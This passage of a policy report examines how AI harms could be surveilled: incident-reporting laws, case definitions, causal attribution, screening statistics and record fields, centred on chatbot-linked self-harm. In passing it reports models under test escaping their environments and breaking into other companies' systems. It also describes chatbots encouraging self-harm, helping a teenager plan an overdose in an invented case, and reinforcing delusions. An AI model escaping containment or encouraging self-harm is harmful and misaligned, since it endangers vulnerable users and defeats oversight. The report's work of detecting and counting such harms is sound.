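Two days later Newsom released recommendations for new legislation. They would expand safety incident reporting, require independent testing, and let the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies them by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other organisations' platforms. If that figure is right, SB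 53 has probably missed dozens of the events its supporters most feared.

A bill followed on 7 December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes it as extending SB 53 to the kind of loss-of-control incident that happened in the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of 15 days, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan is more cautious than the officials Pho cites, and calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year met the existing threshold. A company trying to comply could presumably have the same doubt. The bill would require developers to report more incidents, and sooner, but it still concerns frontier developers and catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't cover a poisoning that followed a chatbot's advice.

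### Duties elsewhere

Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only California, New York and the European Union had passed laws requiring incident reports about AI in general. By November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, named Illinois and New York as states with frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. Some older or narrower rules cover particular products that contain AI. The table compares the main duties.

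| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | OES, or another authority in urgent cases | A yearly anonymised summary, from January 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, a security breach or loss of control | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | No duty to publish the reports |
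| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and the widest harms | National authorities | No duty to publish |
| Federal crash order, US | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | A crash with the system in use at or just before impact | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones | NHTSA | Individual reports, with some details removed |
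| Medical device reports, US | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | A death or serious injury, or for manufacturers a dangerous malfunction | Usually 30 days for manufacturers and 10 working days for hospitals | The FDA, the manufacturer or both | Individual reports |
| SB 243, California | Operators of companion chatbots | Nothing in particular: the report is a yearly count | Yearly, from July 2027 | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Data on the office's website |

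New York's RAISE Act requires faster reporting than SB 53 but has nearly the same gaps in coverage. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as limited to a few developers and to events such as catastrophic harm and loss of control.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition of a serious incident, which includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A suicide could qualify under Article 55 if the provider of a large general-purpose model accepted that the model had directly or indirectly led to it. This condition is hard to meet because the provider may never hear of the death and, if it does, has an interest in finding no link.

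Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Article 73 covers systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the duty in Article 73 will probably have little practical effect.

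Europe also splits its reports between national authorities, which receive those about high-risk systems, and the AI Office in Brussels, which receives those about large general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports, and that each one leads to a separate investigation. An official in Lisbon who receives a report about a hiring program may not know that an official in Warsaw has received a similar report. The act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release, but it specifies no method of analysis, so two companies' results may not be comparable.

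The federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles comes much closer to surveillance. NHTSA introduced it in 2021 and last amended it in 2025. A company has to report a qualifying crash whether or not its software was at fault, which removes much of the argument about causation that a chatbot company could raise. The agency publishes the individual reports, so researchers can see which company's vehicle crashed, where and when. The order does not require companies to report miles driven, so researchers can't calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

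Medical device reports are public too, but they only cover products that count as medical devices. General-purpose chatbots normally do not, even though many people ask them for medical advice. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder. They add that healthcare organisations' caution about AI has led consumers to use general-purpose chatbots for health by default. A manufacturer may have to file a report if a hospital's AI scanner misses a tumour, but nobody has to file one if a chatbot wrongly tells the same patient that the lump is harmless.

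SB 243 is the only one of these laws written for people who confide in chatbots. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the past year and to describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports contain no personal information, and the Office of Suicide Prevention must post the data online.

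A count of referrals measures how often the safeguard worked, so it leaves out users whose distress the chatbot missed. Suppose 10,000 users of a chatbot show signs of suicidal thinking in a year, and the chatbot recognises 8,000 of them and refers each to a crisis line. The company reports 8,000 referrals. An update then makes the chatbot worse at spotting distress, and the next year it recognises only 6,000 out of 10,000. The reported number falls by a quarter, which might look like good news, but the number of users missed has doubled from 2,000 to 4,000.

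### Which harms reach which collector

The collectors overlap on spectacular events and leave large areas of harm uncovered. In the table below, "product rules" means the crash order, medical device reports and SB 243. The European column assumes that a provider learns of the harm and accepts that its system is linked to it.

| Harm | News databases | SB 53 | EU AI Act | US product rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
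| A driverless car kills a pedestrian | Usually | No | No, vehicle law applies | Yes, within five days |
| An AI medical device injures a patient | Sometimes | No | Mostly left to device law | Yes |
| An escaped model hacks a company and nobody gets hurt | Yes, once someone discloses it | Not in the Hugging Face case | Possibly | No |
| A user dies by suicide after confiding in a chatbot | If the family sues or speaks to the press | Almost certainly not | Possibly | Only a count of crisis referrals, from 2027 |
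| A user survives a suicide attempt | Rarely | Almost certainly not | Possibly | Only a count of crisis referrals, from 2027 |
| Chatbot advice leads to a poisoning | If the case is unusual | No | Possibly | No |
| A criminal uses a cloned voice to steal someone's savings | If the sum or method is striking | No | Unclear | No |
| A hiring program unfairly rejects an applicant | Rarely, since few applicants find out | No | Yes in principle, from December 2027 | No |
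| Chatbot use leads to worse sleep, dependence or delayed medical care | Almost never | No | Rarely | No |

The bottom row may well contain the most people. General-purpose AI systems have reached billions of users, so even a small risk affects many of them. If one in 100,000 of a billion users suffered moderately serious harm in a year, 10,000 people would be harmed. AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025 across all kinds of AI. A company might find many of these 10,000 cases in its own conversation logs, but outside the European Union hardly any law would require it to look for them or report what it found.

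## What should count as a case of AI harm?

Anyone searching hospital records or conversation logs for AI harm first needs a case definition. This normally specifies the harm, the people, place and period covered, and the link to a suspected agent, such as a virus, a chemical or a product.

Officials can define a case before they understand its cause. In 2019, American doctors began to see severe lung injuries in people who used e-cigarettes, and within weeks the CDC had a working definition. A case was confirmed if the patient had vaped in the 90 days before symptoms began, a scan showed lung damage, and doctors had found no infection or other plausible diagnosis. It was probable if tests found an infection but doctors did not think it was the only cause. This let health departments across the country count cases in the same way while laboratories looked for the cause, which was probably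 vitamin E acetate, an additive in some cannabis products.

Epidemiologists grade cases as suspected, probable or confirmed because waiting for certainty delays the response. A health officer can act on a suspected measles case the same day, before the laboratory results arrive. A system that counted only confirmed cases would leave out everyone who was never tested.

Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They describe a sequence that starts with a hazard, meaning a dangerous condition in a system. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system comes into contact with the outside world, and may then lead to a near miss or actual harm. Existing definitions differ mainly in how far along this sequence an event must be to count as an incident, and in how severe the harm must be.

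### Three definitions in use

The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. A near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, which counts as a near harm. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count.

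The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates actual from potential harm. It defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and deliberate misuse counts. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a hazard. The case of the robot that the worker switched off is therefore an incident for AIID and a hazard for the OECD.

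The EU AI Act has a stricter definition. A "serious incident" must directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so near misses do not qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets these terms for high-risk systems. It counts conditions that require a hospital stay and psychological disease that impairs daily functioning as serious harm to health. It also limits the clause on rights to breaches that significantly interfere with them on a large scale. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined.

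### Four events under three definitions

Consider four events, the last of which resembles the breaches of summer 2026:

- A driverless taxi turns across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg.
- Police arrest a man for robbery because face recognition software wrongly matched him to a camera image. They release him two days later.
- A man of 24 dies by suicide after months of conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. His parents say it encouraged him.
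- A model under test reaches the internet and breaks into an outside company's systems. Nobody is hurt.

| Event | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi crash | Incident | Incident | Outside the Act's reporting rules |
| Wrongful arrest | Incident | Incident | Probably not, unless it is part of a large pattern |
| Suicide after chatbot use | Incident, on the parents' allegation | Incident, if the chatbot directly or indirectly led to the death | Possibly, under the rules for general-purpose models |
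| Break-in by a model under test | Incident | Incident if it did harm, otherwise a hazard | Disputed |

AIID would accept all four because it requires only an allegation and has no severity threshold beyond ordinary inconvenience. This should make it sensitive, but it will also let in more cases where the AI turns out to have played no part.

The EU column is harder to predict. The taxi isn't covered because motor vehicles have their own EU legislation. A single arrest probably wouldn't count, since the European Commission's example is a biometric system that "frequently" misidentifies people of particular backgrounds. The software's maker could also argue that the police were at fault, because the draft guidance excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors.

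The draft guidance doesn't help with the suicide, because it leaves general-purpose models to separate rules. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists deaths, serious mental or physical harm and serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report, so the dispute would be over whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

The European Commission is considering real cases like the break-in. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's breaches. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*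 (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked the companies, among other things, how many incidents had happened.

Adding up records from these three sources would give a meaningless total. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that inconsistent incident data causes this problem and recommends a standard classification. Governments could keep their own legal thresholds if every record listed separately whether harm occurred, how severe it was, whether the link to AI was alleged or established, and whether the system was still in testing. An analyst could then apply any of the three definitions to the same set of records.

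### How to attribute harm to an AI system

An AI system can be the main cause of a harm, as when a driverless taxi hits a cyclist. It can be one of several causes, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result. It can also be a human offender's tool. A criminal who clones a voice to rob a pensioner may be using software that works exactly as its makers intended. Finally, an AI system can be present without causing the harm. Atherton and McGregor describe a company whose AI programme exposes employees' data through ordinary lapses in access control. The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) leave this case out because the AI did not cause the exposure.

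The wrongful arrest is a case of contribution, since the software made a bad match and the police acted on it without adequate checks. Retraining the software would not improve the police's checks. Investigators should record the AI's role separately from how certain they are about it. For example, they may be sure that a criminal used a voice clone as a tool, but quite unsure whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

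The European Commission's draft guidance and AIID both use a "but-for" test, under which an AI counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened without it. The test works well for the cyclist but badly for suicide, which usually has several causes. The result also depends on what "without the AI" means. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he plans to kill himself, the chatbot changes the subject, and he dies by suicide. The chatbot's response may have made no difference compared with having no chatbot, but he might have survived if it had urged him to call a crisis line. AIID's test covers omissions as well as outputs, but a case definition should also state which comparison it uses.

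Doctors face a similar problem when they judge whether a drug made a patient ill. Many use the Naranjo scale, which Canadian researchers published in 1981. It has ten questions, each worth between minus one and two points. A total of nine or more rates the drug as a "definite" cause, five to eight as "probable", one to four as "possible", and zero or less as "doubtful". The World Health Organization's collaborating centre for drug monitoring uses similar categories but relies on judgement instead of points. Most of the Naranjo questions have an equivalent for chatbots.

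| Question about a drug | Equivalent for a chatbot | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | Did the conversations come before the harm? | People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress |
| Did it ease when the patient stopped taking the drug? | Did the symptoms ease when the person stopped using the chatbot? | Nobody can answer this after a death, and survivors often start treatment at the same time |
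| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | Did the symptoms return when use resumed? | Testing this deliberately would be unethical |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | Did it worsen with longer or more intense use? | Worsening illness may itself increase use |
| Could something else have caused it? | Could illness, bereavement or another crisis explain it? | For self-harm, the answer is nearly always yes |
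| Did a test find a toxic level of the drug? | Does the conversation contain harmful replies? | The company may hold the only full copy |

Keeping the original points would give odd results. Suppose a woman develops delusions after weeks of heavy chatbot use (+2). They worsen with longer sessions (+1), ease when she stops (+1) and return when she resumes (+2). A psychiatrist documents them (+1) and finds no other cause (+2). Her case scores nine, so the chatbot's role would be rated "definite".

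Suppose that a man with depression kills himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. The death followed the conversations (+2), a coroner confirmed it (+1), and the depression alone could have caused it (−1). The case scores two, or "possible". Treating the chatbot's messages as the equivalent of a toxic blood level would add only one point. The scale suits reactions that stop when the patient stops taking the drug, so it would systematically give deaths a low grade.

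For suicides, investigators should therefore give much more weight to the content of the conversation. They have an advantage over doctors studying a drug's harms, because a chatbot, unlike a drug, often leaves a written record of how it acted on the person. Even a complete record cannot prove what would have happened without the chatbot, but it can rule out many false cases.

### A worked definition for self-harm

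The definition below applies these ideas to self-harm in which a conversational AI may have contributed. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it in a clinic. A case of any grade must meet all of these criteria:

- **Harm:** a suicide, a suicide attempt or another deliberate self-injury, recorded by a clinician, coroner or medical examiner. Suicidal thoughts without an act belong in a separate category.
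- **Person:** anyone aged 10 or over.
- **Place:** the person received care or died in the area that the system covers.
- **Time:** the person used a conversational AI in the 90 days before the act.
- **Agent:** software that holds an open-ended exchange in text or speech, including general assistants, companion apps and voice assistants.

The grades depend on evidence of a "harmful reply", meaning one that encouraged self-harm, supplied a method, helped with a plan, discouraged the person from seeking help, or reinforced a delusion that the person acted on. Failing to discourage someone who had clearly stated an intention also counts, as it does in Mengesha and colleagues' question about chatbots and self-harm. Staff should mark these omissions separately so that analysts can exclude them.

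| Grade | Evidence needed in addition to the criteria above |
|---|---|
| Suspected | The person, a relative, a clinician or an investigator says that the person discussed self-harm with the AI in those 90 days, or that the AI played a part |
| Probable | A screenshot, or a specific account from someone who saw the conversation, shows a harmful reply before the act. The method, the timing or the person's own words connect the reply to the act |
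| Confirmed | Two trained reviewers, working separately, read an authenticated log of the 90 days. Both find a harmful reply and judge that it probably contributed, after considering other explanations |

Staff should exclude a case if any of the following is true:

- The person used the AI only for unrelated tasks, or discussed self-harm with it only after the act.
- The injury was accidental. The man who ate sodium bromide would need a separate definition for poisonings.
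- Only someone else used the AI. If classmates made a sexual deepfake of a girl who then harmed herself, the AI was their tool, and the case belongs under another definition.
- Reviewers have read the complete log and found no harmful reply. They mark the case as ruled out but keep the record.

People should not be excluded from the case count because they have a mental illness. The case definition for vaping-related lung injury ruled out patients if an infection could fully explain their lung damage. But depression can make a person more vulnerable to a harmful reply, so excluding people with depression would remove many of those most at risk.

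Suppose a hospital treats a 16-year-old girl for an overdose, and her mother says the girl had been telling a chatbot that she wanted to die. This is a suspected case. It becomes probable if a friend produces a screenshot from the night before in which the chatbot helps her plan the overdose. It is confirmed if the family obtains the full log and two reviewers agree that it shows the same thing. If the log instead shows that the screenshot was fake and that the chatbot had repeatedly urged her to call a crisis line, the reviewers rule the case out.

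A "confirmed" case is less certain here than it is for measles, where a laboratory can find the virus. Two reviewers have judged that the chatbot probably contributed, but they cannot know that the girl would have been safe without it. Cases are also more likely to be confirmed when someone can get the chat log, so a rise in confirmed cases might only mean that a company has started sharing logs more readily.

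The 90-day limit, borrowed from the vaping definition, is somewhat arbitrary. If staff record the actual gap between the last relevant conversation and the act, analysts can try other limits later. Mengesha and colleagues suggest checking whether a definition is too narrow by counting the events that meet some of the criteria but not all. If a search for teenagers' suicides finds few full matches but many adult suicides and teenage attempts with the same pattern, the analyst should consider widening the definition.

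### What a loose screening question costs

Reviewers cannot read conversation logs for every patient who has self-harmed, so a hospital would need a quick question to identify suspected cases. Suppose a country has 100,000 hospital visits for self-harm in a year, and a conversational AI contributed to 1,000 of them. Nurses ask each patient whether they had talked to a chatbot about hurting themselves. The question has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 800 of the 1,000 true cases. Its specificity is 95%, so it correctly leaves 95% of the unrelated visits unflagged.

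| | AI contributed | AI did not contribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged visits, or 14%, are true cases. The other 4,950 are false positives, because a specificity of 95% means that 5% of the 99,000 unrelated visits are flagged. A newspaper that reported 5,750 AI-related injuries would overstate the number almost sixfold.

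The flagged total would also be a poor guide to the trend. If the number of true cases doubled to 2,000 while total visits stayed the same, the question would flag 1,600 true cases and 4,900 false ones. The total would rise by only 13%, to 6,500.

If nurses asked a broader question, only whether patients had recently used a chatbot, and half of the patients with unrelated visits had, there would be 49,500 false positives. A stricter question with 99% specificity and the same sensitivity would flag 1,790 visits, and 45% of them would be true cases.

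The usual solution is to screen loosely and then review the flagged visits. If each review took half an hour, all 5,750 would take 2,875 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. Reviewing a random sample of 575 would take a tenth of the time. Accurate reviewers would find about 80 true cases in that sample and could estimate that there were about 800 among all the flagged visits. They should also sample the visits that the question did not flag. About one in 470 of those is a true case, so the sample would have to be large, but without it nobody would know about the 200 cases the question missed.

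### Harms that do not come as single cases

Some harms have victims who can't be individually identified. Suppose that 10,000 men and 10,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs through a hiring program, which invites 1,200 of the men to interviews but only 900 of the women. If it had treated them equally, about 300 more women would have had an interview. No case definition could pick out those 300 from the 9,100 women who were rejected, because each rejection may look reasonable on its own.

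Existing definitions disagree about whether a case must involve specific people or widespread harm. AIID's editors require identifiable decisions or a bounded group of people, and they file a statistical disparity without either as an issue rather than an incident. The European Commission proposes to count a breach of rights only when it happens on a large scale, so a biased hiring system could qualify, but one woman's rejection would not. Perset and Aranda, writing for the OECD, allow small incidents to add up to a serious one.

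For discrimination in hiring, it would make more sense to count systems than applicants. A surveillance body could require the same audit of every large hiring system each year and report how many showed a gap between groups above a set size. This would need data on all applicants, including those who got an interview, because the harm is visible only when groups are compared.

People who slowly become dependent on a chatbot can be identified, but the harm has no clear date. Someone may go from chatting for ten minutes a day to four hours a day over a year, while losing touch with friends. Health agencies handle a similar problem with alcohol by asking a sample of people the same questions every year and counting those above a threshold. A survey on chatbots could use the European Commission's test of impaired daily functioning, so that long hours alone would not make someone a case. The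 survey would show how many people were dependent at a given time, but not whether chatbots had caused the dependence.

### Will the definitions go out of date?

AI products change quickly, and a definition of harm written for typed chatbots may look dated once most people talk to an assistant that can also act for them. Fixed definitions could leave officials counting the harms of older products and missing new ones, but if officials kept changing the definitions, nobody could compare one year's counts with the next.

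Health agencies deal with this by revising disease definitions and labelling each version. In 1993 the CDC widened its definition of AIDS to include people with HIV who had a very low count of a key immune cell or one of three more illnesses. Reported cases more than doubled that year, to about 103,500, and over half qualified under the new criteria. Because the reports recorded which criteria each patient met, analysts could see that the jump came from the new definition and not from a doubling of the epidemic.

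Two years after its launch, AIID had a backlog of reports that did not fit its definition of an incident (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). One described research showing that small changes to a street sign could fool image recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. The editors added an "issue" category for such reports. The October 2026 guide is Version 2, and its citation instructions call for the version number. But editors who revise an old entry do not have to give all the details about the AI system that they would for a new one, so searches by type of system may miss older incidents.

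A surveillance system for AI could limit the damage from changing definitions by defining harms through what a system did, such as encouraging self-harm, instead of by product name. When a definition does change, staff should also apply the old and new versions side by side for a year. Suppose that version 1 covers only typed conversations and finds 400 cases. The next year, version 2 adds speech and finds 600, of which 420 also meet version 1. The total is 50% higher, but cases under the old definition have risen by only 5%. Staff can make this comparison only if they recorded whether each conversation was typed or spoken.

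## What should each record contain, and where would the cases come from?

Staff need to record the same facts about every event that meets the case definition. Many of these facts are hard to recover later. For example, the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning could not retrieve his conversation with ChatGPT. But a nurse has only a few minutes per patient, so the form has to be short.

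### A minimum record

Two groups have already proposed lists of what to record. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields for the OECD, chosen from 88 in four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) draws on twelve AI databases and frameworks, and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity.

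Both lists are meant to cover every kind of AI harm in every industry. The table compares them with a shorter record for injuries to people.

| Field | Question it helps to answer | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and severity | How many people died, and how many recovered? | Required | Included, with seven severity factors |
| Date and place | Is the number rising, and where? | Optional, country only | Included |
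| Person affected | Who is most at risk? | Optional, in broad groups such as "children" | Included, with whether the person was a user |
| Product, model version and settings | Did the harm begin with an update? | Name and version optional, no field for settings | Technical documents from the company |
| Deploying organisation | Who can fix the problem? | Optional | Included |
| How the person used the system | Which uses are dangerous? | Optional | Purpose of the system only |
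| Safeguards in place | Did a safeguard fail, or was there none? | No field | Included |
| Sequence of events | Did the AI use come before the harm, and when could someone have stepped in? | Free-text description | Start and end dates |
| Source | Does a rise come from one keen clinic or newspaper? | Required | Included where relevant |
| Certainty | How many cases remain without the doubtful ones? | No field | No field |

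The OECD framework requires only seven fields: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Someone could therefore file a complete report without giving the date, the country, the product or the company. Perset and colleagues wanted to keep reporting simple, and they allow national authorities to require more. For surveillance, the date and product should be compulsory, because analysts can't place an undated case in a trend or trace an unnamed product to its maker. Staff should be able to enter "unknown", as long as the form keeps this separate from "no".

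Dixon and Frase want companies to attach documents describing how the model was built and tested. They suggest a shorter form for the public, since a nurse or a parent couldn't supply those documents. Their severity factors include how long the harm lasted, whether anyone can put it right, and whether the person could have opted out. They leave a severity rating scale for later work.

Recording both the deploying organisation and the model helps investigators locate a fault. If two companion apps use the same model and all the cases come from one of them, the likely cause is something that app's company added, such as its instructions to the model. If cases come from both apps, investigators should look at the model first.

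A dated sequence is important because the last message before an injury may explain little. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a review of 36 cases from the media in which the harm followed anywhere from less than 48 hours to months of use.

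The record below continues the invented case of the 16-year-old girl who took an overdose. Her friend has provided a screenshot, but the company has not yet supplied the full log. The product names are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and severity | Deliberate overdose of paracetamol. Two nights in hospital, full recovery expected |
| Date and place | 14 October 2026, at home. County recorded, address left out |
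| Person affected | Girl, 16, user of the product. Previous diagnosis of depression |
| Product, model version and settings | Larkwell companion app, text chat. Halden 3 model, version unknown, last relevant chat at 23:10 on 13 October. Memory on, "best friend" persona |
| Deploying organisation | Larkwell Ltd. Halden Labs supplies the model |
| How the person used the system | Emotional support, two to three hours most nights since June |
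| Safeguards in place | Teenage mode off, because the account gave her age as 19. Crisis-line message appeared on 2 October but not on 13 October |
| Sequence of events | June: starts using the app. 20 September: first tells it she wants to die. 2 October: it urges her to call a crisis line. 13 October: it helps her plan the overdose. 14 October: takes the overdose |
| Source | Emergency nurse, from the girl, her mother and a friend's screenshot. Full log requested |
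| Certainty | Probable, under version 1 of the definition. AI's role: possible contributing cause |

This record gives an investigator at least two leads. The app treated the girl as an adult because she had entered a false age, and the chatbot stopped recommending a crisis line at some point between 2 and 13 October. One case can't establish why the chatbot's behaviour changed. If ten other records showed the same change in the same fortnight, the agency would have good reason to call the company.

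### Why the model version matters

Companies can change a chatbot every week without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it made the chatbot too flattering. If a record says only "ChatGPT", an analyst can't tell whether the person used it before, during or after such an update.

Recording which version of a chatbot each person used can help an analyst tell whether an update caused a rise in reported harm. Suppose that 20 cases of self-harm among a chatbot's users are reported in a normal week. The company gives an update to a randomly chosen half of its users, and 40 cases are reported the next week. The update may have caused the increase, or a news story may have prompted more people to report. If 30 of the 40 people had the new version and 10 had the old one, the update is the more likely explanation, because a news story should have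 increased reports from both groups.

Patients rarely know which version they used, and a company may run several at once. The nurse can record the app and the time of the conversation, and the company can then look up the version in its logs. It would be even simpler for companies to print a version code on every exported chat, as drug makers print a batch number on a packet.

Version numbers would also help researchers who study conversations with chatbots. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, McBain and colleagues measured how often people discuss mental health in them, and want standardised reporting partly so that others can follow changes as models and company policies evolve.

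### Joining records without exposing people

To confirm the girl's case, reviewers need both the hospital's record and the company's log, but neither organisation should get the other's files.

Hospitals and coroners could share codes instead of names. Each would use a formula with a secret key to turn a person's name and date of birth into a code. The same details always produce the same code, so an agency could see that a hospital patient in March and a coroner's case in June were the same person without learning who it was. The agency should not have the key, since anyone with it could run a list of names through the formula and look for matches. A misspelt name would produce a different code, so hospitals would also need a second code based on other details, such as the postcode.

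Joining these records to company logs is harder. An agency that sent the company a list of patients would reveal who had harmed themselves, and the names might not match because many people sign up under a nickname. It would usually be better to ask the patient, or the next of kin after a death, to request the log and give it to the reviewers. The reviewers would read it on a secure computer and send the agency only coded answers, such as whether there was a harmful reply and on what date. DeVerna and colleagues propose a right to one's own health conversations, which would make this much easier. But some people will refuse, and some families will never learn that an account existed.

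Companies also have secrets to protect. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a confidential reporting system in which only government agencies could see sensitive details of an AI system. That restriction seems reasonable for a model's inner workings, but version numbers are less sensitive and should be public so that outside researchers can check whether an update coincided with a rise in harm.

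### Ten possible sources of cases

The table covers the main candidates, each of which misses some cases.

| Source | What it sees | What it misses | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | Injuries, poisonings and suicide attempts | People who stay at home, and chatbot use that nobody mentions | Hospitals, under privacy law |
| Death investigations | Suicides, killings and unexplained deaths, sometimes with the person's phone | Survivors, and chats on locked or deleted accounts | Coroners, medical examiners and police |
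| Poison centres | Poisonings soon after they happen, including mild ones | Harm that involves no substance | The centres and their national associations |
| Crisis lines | Distress before any injury, in the caller's own words | People who never call, and what happens after the call | The operators, under strict confidentiality |
| Consumer complaints | Scams, lost money and disturbing replies | People who do not blame the product or know where to complain | Consumer agencies and companies |
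| Lawsuits | Full chats and internal company documents | Families without a lawyer, and disputes that settle privately | Courts, or the parties if a judge seals the file |
| Insurers | The cost of treatment and of claims against companies | Uninsured losses, and the AI's role if the claim form has no place for it | Insurers |
| Company logs | The conversation, the model version and any safeguard that triggered | What happened after the user closed the app | The company |
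| Staff reports | Faults that a company knows about but has not disclosed | Harm outside the company's view, and staff who fear dismissal | The employee, and whoever receives the report |
| Population surveys | Mild harm, and users who came to no harm | Deaths and very rare injuries | The survey organisation |

Poison centres would be an easy place to start because their staff already ask callers what they swallowed and why. Asking where the idea came from would take seconds and could reveal more cases like the bromide poisoning.

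Company logs cover far more people than any clinic could. *AI's growing role in mental healthcare*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports one company's estimate that about 1.2 million users a week express suicidal thoughts on its platform. The company can't tell from the logs how many of them later attempted suicide. Stanford HAI notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, and that policymakers and the public can't get access to it. An agency that relied on logs alone would therefore depend for its data on the companies it was meant to monitor.

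### Has anyone asked about AI in medical or death records?

A few clinicians and researchers have begun to look for cases. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* (Lindo, 2026) describes a clinic in Ibadan, Nigeria, that added questions about technology to its routine interviews in 2025. Of 28 patients with anxiety, depression or stress, 12 described stress related to AI, and three said that chatbots had worsened their suicidal thoughts. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate, but the clinic was able to collect these reports during ordinary care.

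Danish researchers instead searched notes that hospital staff had already written. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how they screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with 20 alternative spellings. They found 181 matching notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example to relieve loneliness. To protect patients, the researchers gave no exact figures for any diagnosis with fewer than five cases.

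These 38 patients are about one in 1,400 of those whose records the researchers searched, but this ratio is weak evidence of how common the harm is. Nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only another product by name. The lead researcher told Aarhus University that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg". Potentially harmful use appeared in the notes more often over time, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

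Asking patients directly about chatbot use should find more cases. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests that clinicians ask which models a patient uses, for what purpose, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. The answers may still be incomplete, since *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't disclose what they told it.

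Relatives can sometimes supply missing information. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department with delusions and hallucinations. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not been sleeping, so doctors had to look for physical causes too.

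No coroner or medical examiner appears to have piloted a routine question about AI. Interviews with relatives and doctors may not reveal chatbot use. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who had told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. An investigator would have had to check her ChatGPT account to find this out.

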